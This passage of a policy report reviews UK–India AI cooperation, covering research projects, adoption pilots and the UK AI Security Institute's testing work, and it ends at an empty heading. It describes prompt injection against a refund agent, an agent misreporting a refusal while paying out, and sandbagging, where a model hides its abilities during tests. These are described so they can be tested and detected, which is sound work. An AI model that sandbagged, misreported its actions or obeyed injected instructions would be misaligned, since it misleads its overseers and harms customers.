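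The centre's natural work in health and finance is assurance. For example, its researchers could use a hospital's own system to test whether an AI assistant built on a frontier model gives patients safe advice. Testing frontier models themselves would require security specialists and often an agreement with the developer, and there is no public sign that the centre has either.

Narayan seems to treat AI adoption and AI security as separate kinds of work. In an interview during his December visit, which appears in Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026), he named three priorities for the two countries. The second was AI adoption, which covers most of the joint centre's known subjects, and his examples included British healthcare and financial services. The third was AI security, where he said "we can do a lot more together", but he did not suggest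 doing that work through the joint centre.

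## What have universities, funders and companies done together?

Most joint AI research by British and Indian universities either predates the TSI or has no visible connection with it. The AI projects that come from the TSI are recent and mostly about applying AI. They include a mentoring programme for socially useful AI in early 2026 and four company pilots that the British government announced on 3 December 2026. One pilot is about checking AI agents, but none of the projects tests frontier models.

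### Research money from before the TSI

The largest joint research fund that includes AI dates from April 2023, fifteen months before the TSI. George Freeman, then Britain's science minister, and his Indian counterpart, Jitendra Singh, announced it at a meeting of the Science and Innovation Council in London. UKRI put in £16 million and the Indian government matched it, according to Labmate Online's *UK-India SIC heralds strengthening of Research and Innovation Partnership* (2023). The money was for four joint programmes on farmed animal health, sustainable industry, earthquakes and similar hazards, and "technology and skills".

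AI was a small part of this. Chemistry World lists AI, machine learning and bio-imaging together among the areas the agreement would fund. They probably belonged to the technology and skills programme, since the other three programmes cover different subjects. The ministers did not announce a separate figure for AI. Some of the other research, such as a project on detecting disease in farmed shrimp, may well use AI as a tool, but that hardly makes it AI research.

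Britain also had a reason to sign such agreements that was unrelated to AI or India. Chemistry World points out that Britain's participation in Horizon Europe, the EU's large research fund, was on hold at the time, and that Britain had spent two years making research deals with individual countries instead.

British ministers still cite joint research as a strength of the relationship. In *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a UK government announcement published for the AI summit in New Delhi that February, they said the two countries were investing "tens of millions" in such research. Their examples were batteries, rural telecoms and genomic medicine, and none came from AI.

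### Responsible AI UK and IIT Madras

The clearest research link on responsible AI is between RAi UK, the British network that ran the September 2024 sandpit, and IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI. The University of Southampton leads RAi UK, and seven other British universities take part. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* puts UKRI's investment in the network at £31 million over five years, and RAi UK has more recently given a figure of £35 million. The money funds all of the network's work, so these totals give little indication of how much goes to India.

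RAi UK lists 24 participants at the Neemrana sandpit, including seven from Southampton and one from Google. Danish Pruthi, who works on evaluating language models and removing their biases, came from the Indian Institute of Science. Of the four universities in the TSI factsheet, only Oxford had no one there.

Two projects came out of it. RAi UK's *Research sandpits* describes how early-career researchers from the two centres refined their ideas at a further workshop that November, with help from senior academics. The Madras centre pays for its fellows' time, research expenses and travel, and RAi UK does the same for the British researchers. This is a sensible way to run a small project because neither side has to send money abroad, but it means there is no single grant to look up. RAi UK does not give a sum for either project.

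One of the two is Off-grid AI Deployments. Many AI tools send a user's photo or recording to a distant data centre, so they are of little use in a village where the power and internet keep failing. The researchers are building classifiers that work despite these failures. Classifiers are small programs that sort images or sounds into categories. For example, one might run on a cheap device and recognise a crop disease from a photo.

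The team left open what the classifiers should be for. According to RAi UK's *Responsible AI to enable flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), researchers take working classifiers to workshops in Indian and British communities and use them to find out what people there would want. The communities then collect their own data and judge the results, so that they can update the models locally. The team was doing fieldwork in India in June 2025. It is too early to say whether people will keep using the tools after the researchers leave, which is when projects like this often fail.

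The sandpit and its two projects were probably independent of the TSI, although the sandpit took place two months after the launch and involved the same universities. RAi UK describes the sandpit as the work of the two centres and doesn't mention the TSI, and organisers would normally need more than two months to arrange a four-day residential workshop for researchers from two countries. The governments may still have had the same relationships in mind when they wrote the factsheet. The Madras centre also works with the University of Hull in Britain, which is not an RAi UK member. IIT Madras lists a project of exchange visits with Hull in support of "ongoing" joint work on responsible AI.

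RAi UK has since moved a little closer to AI safety. In October 2025 it launched an International Ambassadors Council, whose first meetings included people from India, China, Australia and the United States. RAi UK (2025) reports that they wanted a network connecting research institutions with AI safety institutes, and gave priority to "joint testing". The council did not specify what its members would test, but given RAi UK's other work they may have meant deployed systems. It planned to meet in Delhi in February 2026.

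### Speech technology for languages without writing

Amplify, another RAi UK project, has more published research behind it. Simon Robinson of Swansea University leads it, working with the University of Edinburgh and partners in India. The team also works in South Africa and Kenya. The team aims to let people talk to computers in languages that existing speech systems don't support, including some that have no written form.

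The lack of writing is a serious obstacle because engineers usually train a speech recogniser on many hours of transcribed recordings. The program learns from these which sounds go with which words. An unwritten language has no transcripts, and even a language with a script may have too few transcribed recordings.

One way round this is to leave out the text. For example, a farmer could photograph a damaged crop and record a spoken description. When a neighbour later asks aloud about the same kind of damage, a program can compare the sounds of the question with those of the stored descriptions, without needing to recognise every word, and bring up the photo whose description matches most closely.

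The Amplify team started from the UnMute Toolkit, which Swansea and Edinburgh researchers designed with speakers of minority languages. RAi UK's white paper lists two conference papers from 2024, one on speech technology for unwritten languages and one on the toolkit. The team took the toolkit to workshops and hackathons and changed it in response to users' feedback. Users wanted it to be easier to operate, and they worried about privacy and who would control the recordings. A voice recording can identify the speaker, and a small community might not want an outside company to own the only large collection of its speech.

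The researchers launched the resulting toolkit in Guwahati, in north-east India, and set up training so that local people could use it on their own. RAi UK says the launch showed that the toolkit was viable in the real world. This seems generous, because the researchers were there to help and the audience was presumably interested. Error rates and a count of regular users would be better evidence, but RAi UK's case study includes neither.

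The work behind Amplify predates the TSI, since the research in the 2024 papers must have begun before July of that year. Amplify does have people in common with the Madras work. Thomas Reitmaier, lead author on both papers, and his Swansea colleague Gavin Bailey were at the Neemrana sandpit.

### The bias challenges, the expert report and the Turing Institute

Results from the research that the governments promised in the TSI itself are harder to find. Their most concrete plan was for joint challenges in detecting bias, and Britain had already run a similar programme at home, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. It funded four projects, according to a UK government policy paper. For example, the Open University worked on fairer AI in higher education, and the Alan Turing Institute made a toolkit that small companies could use to check the fairness of language models in finance.

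The British challenge shows why a joint one would be difficult. Organisations have to decide what a fair outcome is before they can measure it, and the government found that they lacked guidance on this. Purely technical fixes can also cause legal problems. For example, a lender whose model approves fewer women than men could breach British equality law by lowering the threshold for women only. The organisers of a UK–India challenge would have to settle these questions under two legal systems. Indian teams would probably also want to test for caste, which British lending data rarely records.

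A single general web search found no joint challenge or shared bias platform, but one search is not enough to rule them out.

The same search found no sign of the expert report that the governments said they would commission on where the two countries should collaborate. Two other papers contain advice on the TSI, but neither seems to be that report, because the May 2025 analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues comes from a think tank and techUK presents its joint recommendations with the Confederation of Indian Industry as the voice of industry.

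There is similarly little information on the Alan Turing Institute, the only British AI centre that the governments named as a partner for Indian institutions. It helped organise a UK–India event on AI with Infosys, the Indian technology company, and the British High Commission in New Delhi. Wilton Park, which runs policy conferences for the British government, hosted the event and identified skills, research, and ethics and governance as weaknesses the countries shared. The date is unclear, so the event may have come before the TSI. The general search behind this account did not cover the Turing's own website and may well have missed research partners in India.

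The governments also promised new research partnerships alongside the UK-India Education Research Initiative, which is much older than the TSI. Tripathi, who heads higher education programmes at the British Council, writes that the education initiative supported 33 new partnerships, with examples in green transport, hybrid aircraft and carbon capture. AI has a minor place in similar schemes. The British Council's 2025–26 grants for universities and industry include one to Ulster University and an Indian partner for manufacturing robots that use computer vision, though the purpose is mainly to improve teaching.

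### Projects that universities and charities started themselves

British and Indian universities seem to do a good deal of AI research together without a government initiative. Imperial College London has research links with more than 400 Indian institutions and about 2,000 joint publications from the past five years, according to its *India Connect Fund selects latest round of UK-India research projects*. Only some of that research involves AI. Imperial runs its own India Connect Fund to help new projects start, and the latest round included work on climate, digital health and nanorobotics.

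Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, is funding a study of an AI chatbot for girls in rural India who suffer from low mood and anxiety. The researchers will adapt the chatbot to local culture and then test it at a larger scale, according to Daily Excelsior's *India, UK conduct scale-up study of AI-enabled mental health tool*. Ceire Costelloe, who leads Imperial's part, says her team will evaluate the tool properly with real-world data. The study is closer to safety work than most of the joint projects, because a chatbot that mishandles a distressed teenager could do serious harm. It has no apparent link to the TSI.

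The British government has also used its aid programmes to fund AI work that includes India. In February 2026 it announced an Asian observatory to support responsible AI and its governance across South and South-East Asia. The observatory is part of AI for Development, a programme that Britain launched with partners at the 2023 Bletchley summit and has given £58 million. That is much more than any sum announced for AI under the TSI, but counting it as UK–India money would be misleading, because two of the three projects announced that month were for Africa and India is one of many countries the observatory will cover.

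### Programmes for companies

The TSI's own AI work is easier to identify among companies and other practitioners. The clearest example of a project it created is the Collaborative AI Innovation Programme for Social Impact. Subhajit Basu, a law professor at Leeds who mentored the teams, pressed them on whether their work would withstand scrutiny from regulators and public institutions, according to the University of Leeds. No list of the selected teams or figure for their funding was found, so it is unclear whether any of the tools reached users.

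The UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026) describes a reception in Delhi, held around the same summit, where British and Indian companies pitched their products. More than a thousand guests were invited. Lindy Cameron, the British high commissioner, credited the TSI with supporting new British and Indian innovations but did not name any. *India And UK Startup Ecosystems Explore AI Collaboration* (Khanna, 2026) reports that Indian start-up founders visited the UK that summer. Such visits may lead to contracts, but they are not joint projects.

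Other exchange schemes cover AI only in part or not at all. Innovate UK's *Global Business Innovation Programme* (2026) offered to pay for British telecoms companies to visit India, with AI for running networks as one of its themes. India's Department of Science and Technology has a start-up exchange with Britain, probably the InnoXchange programme from the October 2025 visit. The exchange's theme for its first year is advanced manufacturing, particularly batteries, semiconductors and electronics.

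### The AI Adoption Accelerator

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced the first four pilots of the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, which pairs British companies that have an AI product ready to sell with Indian companies willing to try it. The British companies won their places in what the Cabinet Office called a "Dragon's Den-style competition", after the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

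| British company | Indian partner | What they will try |
|---|---|---|
| Disseqt AI | CRED | Ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents |
| Exception | Infosys | AI agents for regulated industries such as finance |
| Vortex IQ | HCLTech | A tool that finds money a company has earned but failed to collect |
| Network Science | HCLTech | An "enterprise brain" that connects over 100 business systems with several AI models |

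(The Cabinet Office spelled the partner in the last two pilots in two different ways, but Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme* (2026) identifies it as HCLTech.)

Three of the pilots are meant to save money or improve how a business runs. Vortex IQ's tool might detect, for example, that a supplier did extra work and never invoiced for it. Exception hopes its agents will cut operating costs "dramatically", a sales claim that Infosys has yet to test. The Network Science pilot carries the most obvious security risk, because a system with access to a hundred others could spread an error or an intrusion widely. The companies say the system will be secure, and the pilot is a chance to test that.

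The government did not announce how much money the companies would get, when the pilots would start or how they would be evaluated. It described the Accelerator as strengthening a technology partnership centred on the TSI, so it seems fair to count the scheme as a product of the TSI, though the companies could have made similar deals without it.

The two governments also launched a UK-India Youth Hackathon with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media firm. Mixed teams of students from both countries will compete for cash, mentoring and internships. The hackathon was still being planned in December 2026, with applications due to open in the new year.

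### What Disseqt and CRED might check

The pilot with CRED, whose app rewards people for paying their credit card bills, is the only one of the four whose main purpose is to check AI. The government did not say which of CRED's agents Disseqt will work on or what tests it will use. But assurance of AI agents tends to involve similar steps whoever does it, which an invented example can illustrate.

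Suppose CRED has an agent that handles payment complaints. It reads a customer's message, looks up the transaction, decides whether to refund the customer and sends the money. A chatbot that misunderstood the complaint would give a wrong answer, which the customer might question, but this agent could pay the wrong person.

The assurance team would first write down what the agent is allowed to do. The agent might be able to refund up to 2,000 rupees by itself, but have to pass larger claims and suspected fraud to an employee. It should never show one customer another's data. The team needs rules this specific because it can't test an instruction like "behave responsibly".

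The team would then stress-test the agent with thousands of invented complaints in a copy of the system where no real money moves. Some customers would write half in Hindi and half in English, and some would claim the same refund twice. In some tests, the team would stop the payment record from loading to see whether the agent admits that it doesn't know or makes something up. Other tests would be deliberate attacks. For example, a fraudster might upload a receipt containing a hidden instruction to ignore the agent's refund limit, a trick known as prompt injection.

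The testers would repeat each case many times, because an agent built on a language model can react differently to the same message. They would check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because it might tell a customer that it had refused the claim when it had sent the money.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If an agent fails independently with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it passes *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% shows that after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 clean tests that is 0.3%, so an agent handling 100,000 complaints a month could still get 300 of them wrong. This assumes that the invented complaints resemble the real ones, which fraudsters will try to prevent.

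This is why the pilot also covers monitoring. Once the agent is working with real customers, software can record each step it takes and raise an alarm if, say, refunds suddenly double. Monitoring also catches changes that nobody at CRED made. If the agent runs on another company's model, an update to that model may change the agent's behaviour overnight, and the team would have to run the old tests again.

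Even a company that tests an agent very well can govern it badly. Governing the agent means deciding who is responsible for it, including who approves changes to its limits and who can switch it off. The company also needs records good enough to explain a disputed refund to a customer or regulator months later.

Disseqt would presumably run its tests with CRED's own instructions and limits in place. Frontier testers try to find the most the underlying model can do, so they may give it better tools and many attempts, and sometimes they use a version without safeguards.

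A good result in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do in the other. CRED's agent might follow every refund rule even though the model behind it could write working attack code for someone else. A much weaker model that would not worry frontier testers might repeatedly send refunds to the wrong people. British ministers made a similar distinction in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, describing the AI Security Institute's checks on model safeguards as complementing work on bias.

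The two share some methods. Prompt injection is a problem for both, and engineers who learn to test agents at CRED would have some of the skills that frontier testing needs. How much others learn from the pilot will depend on what the companies publish. The failure rates would be the most useful result, but the companies have little commercial reason to release them, because Disseqt would presumably like CRED as a customer and CRED won't want to advertise its agent's failures.

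### Where the money and activity are

The sums that funders have published are mostly for research, and none of them is for UK–India AI work alone.

| Work | Link to the TSI | Published money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 research agreement | Older | £16 million from UKRI, matched by India, for all subjects | Research |
| Amplify | Older | No figure found | Research |
| RAi UK's two projects with IIT Madras's centre | Independent | No figure for the projects; £31–35 million for RAi UK as a whole | Research |
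| Mental health chatbot study | Independent | No figure found | Research |
| Asian AI observatory | Independent | Part of a £58 million programme for many countries | Governance and adoption |
| Social-impact programme | Created by it | No figure found | Adoption |
| AI Adoption Accelerator | Presented as part of the partnership around it | No figure found | Adoption, with one assurance pilot |
| Youth Hackathon | Presented as part of the partnership around it | No figure found | Skills and adoption |

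Adding these figures together would not show how much funding goes to UK–India AI cooperation, because most of the money goes to other subjects or other countries. The same applies to the £24 million for the Connectivity and Innovation Centre, where AI is one theme of a telecoms programme.

Research probably still gets more money than adoption, because even a small share of these funds would pay for several researchers, while a short pilot of a ready-made product can be cheap. But most new activity under the TSI is adoption. All three of the TSI's own programmes in the table began in 2026, and each aims at tools people can use soon.

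Most of the safety work is part of other projects, such as the privacy rules in Amplify or the evaluation of the mental health chatbot. The Disseqt pilot is the only company project devoted to safety, and it has no published budget. None of the money in the table is earmarked for frontier testing.

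## What does the UK AI Security Institute do, and what does it offer partner governments?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable AI models, often before companies release them, and researches how to make them safer. Britain has agreed with the United States, Singapore and Australia to share information and work on common testing methods. Researchers anywhere can use the institute's software without an agreement. The institute probably can't give a partner an unreleased model, because the models belong to the companies that build them.

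### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to the AI Security Institute, it grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Peter Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. In his statement, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns. He said its work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department handled. The TSI's most concrete AI commitments concerned bias, so the institute was not the obvious body to carry them out.

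Kyle did make some changes. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. He wanted it to test models from any country, whether or not the developer had released them for download. He promised to share the research with "our allies" but did not name the countries.

The institute's research seems to have changed less than its name. It still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves without permission, and how they might influence people's views. These are safety questions even when no criminal or hostile state is involved.

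### Staff, money and place in government

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Large tests need a lot of computing power, and the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

The institute's funding is growing. The government set aside £240 million for it in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The new money would last nearly two years at the earlier rate, but it is unclear how many years it has to cover.

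By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Adam Beaumont, then its director, had given the same figure seven months earlier, so the actual total by July was probably higher.

The July 2026 reorganisation brought the institute closer to the prime minister by moving it to the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office, the prime minister also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would include an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Jade Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, is now its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). The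 institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

### How a frontier test works

The details differ between risks and models, but a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks would go roughly as follows.

Anyone can test a public model, but the institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Developers have still cooperated. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos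 and Fable models before their release.

The testers then have to turn a broad worry into a question they can answer. "Could this model break into a small company's network without human help?" is a better question than "Is this model dangerous?" because it specifies the attacker, the target and what would count as success. How much the model would help a beginner is a separate question that needs a different experiment.

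For the first question, the team would build practice targets on computers cut off from the internet. The tasks might range in difficulty from finding the flaw in a short program to getting into a simulated office network, moving from one machine to another and reading a particular file. The team could put a secret code in that file so that a computer can check whether the model reached it. The testers also need new tasks, because a model may have been trained on the solutions to published ones.

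Next they run the model with the tools a human would have, such as a command line, and let it try each task many times. They repeat the tasks because an attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas the company in the assurance example wants its refund agent to succeed nearly every time. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore have about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

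The result also depends on how much computing power the testers use. With more of it, a model can work for longer on each attempt, try more approaches and correct more mistakes. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which the institute warned that tests run with little computing power may underestimate what a model can do. A new institute in another country could run the same tasks as the British team with a tenth of the computing power and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

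Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, says the institute has also experimented with ways to detect "sandbagging", where a model deliberately hides its abilities during a test. Its researchers also read step-by-step records of what AI agents did. Unlike a final score, these records often show whether a model was unable to do a task, refused it or stopped because a tool had broken.

Testers usually need a human comparison to interpret a model's score. They can time security experts on the same tasks. "The model completed a task that takes an expert six hours" means more to a minister than "the model scored 62%". With this sort of measure, the institute found in late 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.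 At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in two years, from an hour's work to a full working day. The pace has probably been faster since then. By May 2026 the British government was saying that AI's cyber abilities were advancing faster than ever.

In biology and chemistry, the institute found that models beat researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge. Because knowledge doesn't guarantee laboratory skill, it also studied whether models help non-experts in the laboratory, and found that with a model's help, they could succeed at work that had been beyond them. To study persuasion, researchers have to measure effects on people. The institute's study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants.

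Finally, the team reports its findings to the developer, which needs the details to fix weaknesses before release. Beaumont says joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their safeguards. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute recommends ways to reduce the risks it finds, as Parallel Parliament records. The institute also briefs ministers and security officials, and runs exercises to prepare them for a crisis. The public usually gets a shorter report, because a full account of a working attack would help attackers.

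The findings can also help governments that never see the model. Some developers publish "open" models for anyone to download, while others keep "closed" models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. A developer can watch how customers use a closed model and block someone who misuses it, but can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it. If the institute finds a worrying ability in a closed model, an early warning would give other countries time to repair their systems before an open model has the same ability.

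### Software and grants that need no treaty

Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, is the easiest part of its work for another country to use, because anyone can download it, read the code and change it.

An Inspect test has three main parts. The first is a set of tasks, each with a correct answer or some other definition of success. The second is a procedure for the model to follow, which might be a single question or many steps with tools. The third is a scoring rule. The software sends the tasks to the model, records what happens and calculates the results. A team can run the same test on another model by changing little more than the model's name.

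Some tests require a model to run code it has written, which could damage the tester's computers. The institute has released add-ons for these tests, including InspectSandbox, which runs code in an isolated environment, and InspectCyber, which is used for cyber tests. A university could use these tools to study frontier risks in an open model without asking the British government or the developer.

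British officials praise Inspect, as one would expect, and Beaumont calls the institute's tools the most widely used of any backed by a government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri provide outside support for this, writing that several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one. They think Inspect could become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new testing companies and keep the institute influential.

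Common software also makes joint work easier. If two institutes run the same Inspect test on the same model and get different results, they can compare settings and records to find out why. Users still need good tasks, security or biology experts, and money for computing. Inspect is general-purpose software, so someone could also use it outside frontier testing, for AI assurance work such as testing a bank's chatbot.

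Grants are another way to work with the institute, which is distributing more than £15 million for research into solutions to AI risks. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund could therefore pay for at least 25 projects. The institute says it wants its grants to speed up progress "globally", so at least some of the money may be open to researchers abroad, though each scheme can set its own rules.

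The institute's programmes for outside researchers received thousands of proposals in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless warn against turning the institute into a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest resource and other bodies can give out grants. They have a point, but a £200,000 grant could matter a great deal to a small group in a country with few other funders for this work.

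### The agreements with other governments

Britain and the United States signed the first of the three agreements in April 2024 and said they would develop similar partnerships with other countries (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*). Singapore followed that November (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, 2024). Narayan signed the Australian agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026 (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

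The table compares what the governments announced.

| | United States, April 2024 | Singapore, November 2024 | Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Models' abilities and risks, and technical research | Knowledge exchange between the two institutes | Frontier AI abilities, including in cyberattacks and defence, and research findings |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | No specific plan | No specific plan |
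| Common methods | A common approach to safety testing | Joint testing frameworks and work on international standards | Best practice for testing and evaluation |
| Joint research | Yes | Yes, on safer systems and managing risk | Yes, including ways to measure and test risks |
| Staff exchanges | Both sides will explore them | No announced plan | Possible |

The promises are modest. None of the announcements includes a budget or a deadline, and even in the American one the governments only "intend" to hold a joint test. Singapore's ministry adds that its agreement covers frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property rights. Two institutes that write a test together need such rules to settle who owns it and who else may see it.

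A partner doesn't need an established institute. Australia's was still "being established" when the governments signed their memorandum, according to the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Access to British methods and staff may be worth more to a new body than to an experienced one.

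Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute also had agreements with "other international partners", but she did not name them. According to Parallel Parliament, she added that it works especially closely with Britain's security partners on matters of shared national security. Britain may therefore share the most sensitive information through older defence and intelligence relationships, and a country could have an agreement with the institute without seeing much of that information.

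Lloyd also said the institute coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national bodies that work on testing methods. A country can work with the institute through the network without signing a separate agreement.

### Did joint tests follow?

After the American agreement, the UK and US institutes tested two models together and published the results in late 2024, first for an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then for OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release, whereas the agreement had mentioned only a publicly accessible model.

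The effect of the Singapore agreement is harder to isolate. The British and Singaporean institutes have taken part in joint testing exercises, but these were through the International Network and involved other countries, so the two institutes might have taken part without the agreement. It is too early to expect results with Australia.

The American case also shows that an agreement does not guarantee access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes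 the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government.

Britain had the closest of these partnerships with Washington and still lost access for more than two weeks. A third country that hoped to see unreleased American models through Britain would be in a weaker position, since it would presumably need consent from the developer and perhaps the White House. Britain can more freely share its own methods, general findings and staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see an advantage in the institute belonging to neither AI superpower, which might make it a more acceptable partner for governments that don't want to depend on Washington or Beijing.

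### What would count as reaching a partner country

A speech in favour of safe AI, a summit invitation or a joint project on bias is very weak evidence that frontier testing has reached a partner, however useful the project may be. Any of the following would be better evidence, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

- The UK institute and a named body in the partner country test the same frontier model together, and publish the results or at least confirm that the test took place.
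- Staff from one institute work at the other on frontier testing.
- The two governments sign an agreement that names both institutes and covers the abilities or safeguards of frontier models.
- The UK institute regularly gives the partner government findings that it has not published. Outsiders would probably learn of this only if one side confirmed it.
- Researchers in the partner country receive a grant from the institute for work on frontier risks.
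- A public body in the partner country uses Inspect to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, even without British help.

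## Has the UK institute's frontier testing reached India?

There is no public evidence that it has. There is also no public record of an agreement between the UK AI Security Institute and an Indian body, or of a joint test of a frontier model. The closest sign of contact is a provisional conference agenda from December 2025 that names someone from the UK institute. India announced its own IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, but most projects linked to it concern responsible AI.

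These findings rest on general web and news searches up to early December 2026, including searches for an agreement between the two countries and for anything signed during Narayan's December visit. The searches did not cover the two institutes' own websites or British parliamentary answers. They also included no separate searches for joint tests, staff exchanges or Indian users of Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so whether any of these exist is unknown.

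### Possible links between the two countries

| Link | What is public |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two institutes | A web search found none |
| Joint test of a frontier model | Unknown |
| Staff exchange or visit | One name on a provisional agenda, December 2025 |
| British institute's grants to Indian researchers | Grants to 60 projects in eight countries, but it is unclear whether India is one of them |
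| Indian use of Inspect | Unknown |
| Indian part in multi-country tests, including tests in Indian languages | Unknown |
| Institute session at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi | British ministers announced the grants as the summit closed, but no session is known |

An agreement should be the easiest of these to find, because governments like to announce them, as Britain and Australia did in May 2026. The lack of a similar announcement with India is fairly good evidence that Britain and India had no such agreement. But Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in March that the British institute had agreements with partners she did not name, and India could be one of them.

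A few weeks after the Australian agreement, the Indian high commissioner in London, P Kumaran, met Emran Mian, the top official at DSIT, which still ran the institute. They discussed AI, emerging technologies, research and the trade agreement, according to Prokerala's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026). The High Commission's short public summary did not mention AI security or testing.

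In December 2025, IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) held a two-day meeting on "Safe and Trusted AI" ahead of the New Delhi summit. Its main subject was an "AI Safety Commons", which IIT Madras (2025) describes as an open, shared collection of resources. The agenda, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, lists Patrick Keane of the UK AI Security Institute on a panel about what such a commons could do for the Global South. The organisers had marked the panellists "TBD" (to be decided), so he may not have taken part.

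The agenda also listed officials from MeitY and India's foreign ministry, and Keane's panel was to include Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. If Keane attended, the meeting could have started a working relationship. But the panel had 85 minutes for at least four speakers, and discussing shared tools in public involves much less cooperation than testing a model together.

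The grants come from the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems work as intended. Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Narayan announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, the last day of the summit. The fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the 60 projects received all of it, the average grant would be £450,000, but a second round was to follow, so the average was probably lower.

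If India is one of the eight countries, the grant would link it to the British institute. The grant might still have little to do with testing, because alignment researchers mostly try to make models behave better.

Use of Inspect is hard to observe from outside, because an Indian student could download it and the British institute might never know. The best evidence would be an Indian paper or a published set of tests that names the software.

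Indian researchers have also built their own testing software. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes an automated tool for testing conversational AI across tasks, subjects and languages, with more than 400 test cases and 48 metrics. The centre has also made a dataset for detecting Indian stereotypes. Both are closer to assurance and responsible AI than to frontier testing.

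### What India could add to a joint test

Indian testers could probably contribute most by testing models in Indian languages. A developer may have used mainly English examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model may refuse less reliably when the requests are in Telugu or in the mix of Hindi and English that many people type.

Suppose British and Indian testers wrote 200 requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for help stealing someone's bank details. Native speakers would translate them into Telugu, because a machine translation might turn a clear request into a confusing one. The testers would give both versions to the same model with the same settings, and people fluent in each language would judge the answers.

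If the model complied with 4 of 200 requests in English and 20 of 200 in Telugu, its failure rate would be 2% in English and 10% in Telugu. That gap of eight percentage points is more than three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The testers would still have to read the 20 answers, because a model that is bad at Telugu may agree to help and then produce nonsense, in which case the failure rate would overstate the danger. Such a model could also score well only because it didn't understand the requests.

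A test like this needs no unreleased model and little secret information, so two governments could start with one before trusting each other with more. It is unclear whether an Indian institution has joined any of the International Network's multi-country tests.

### The February 2026 summit

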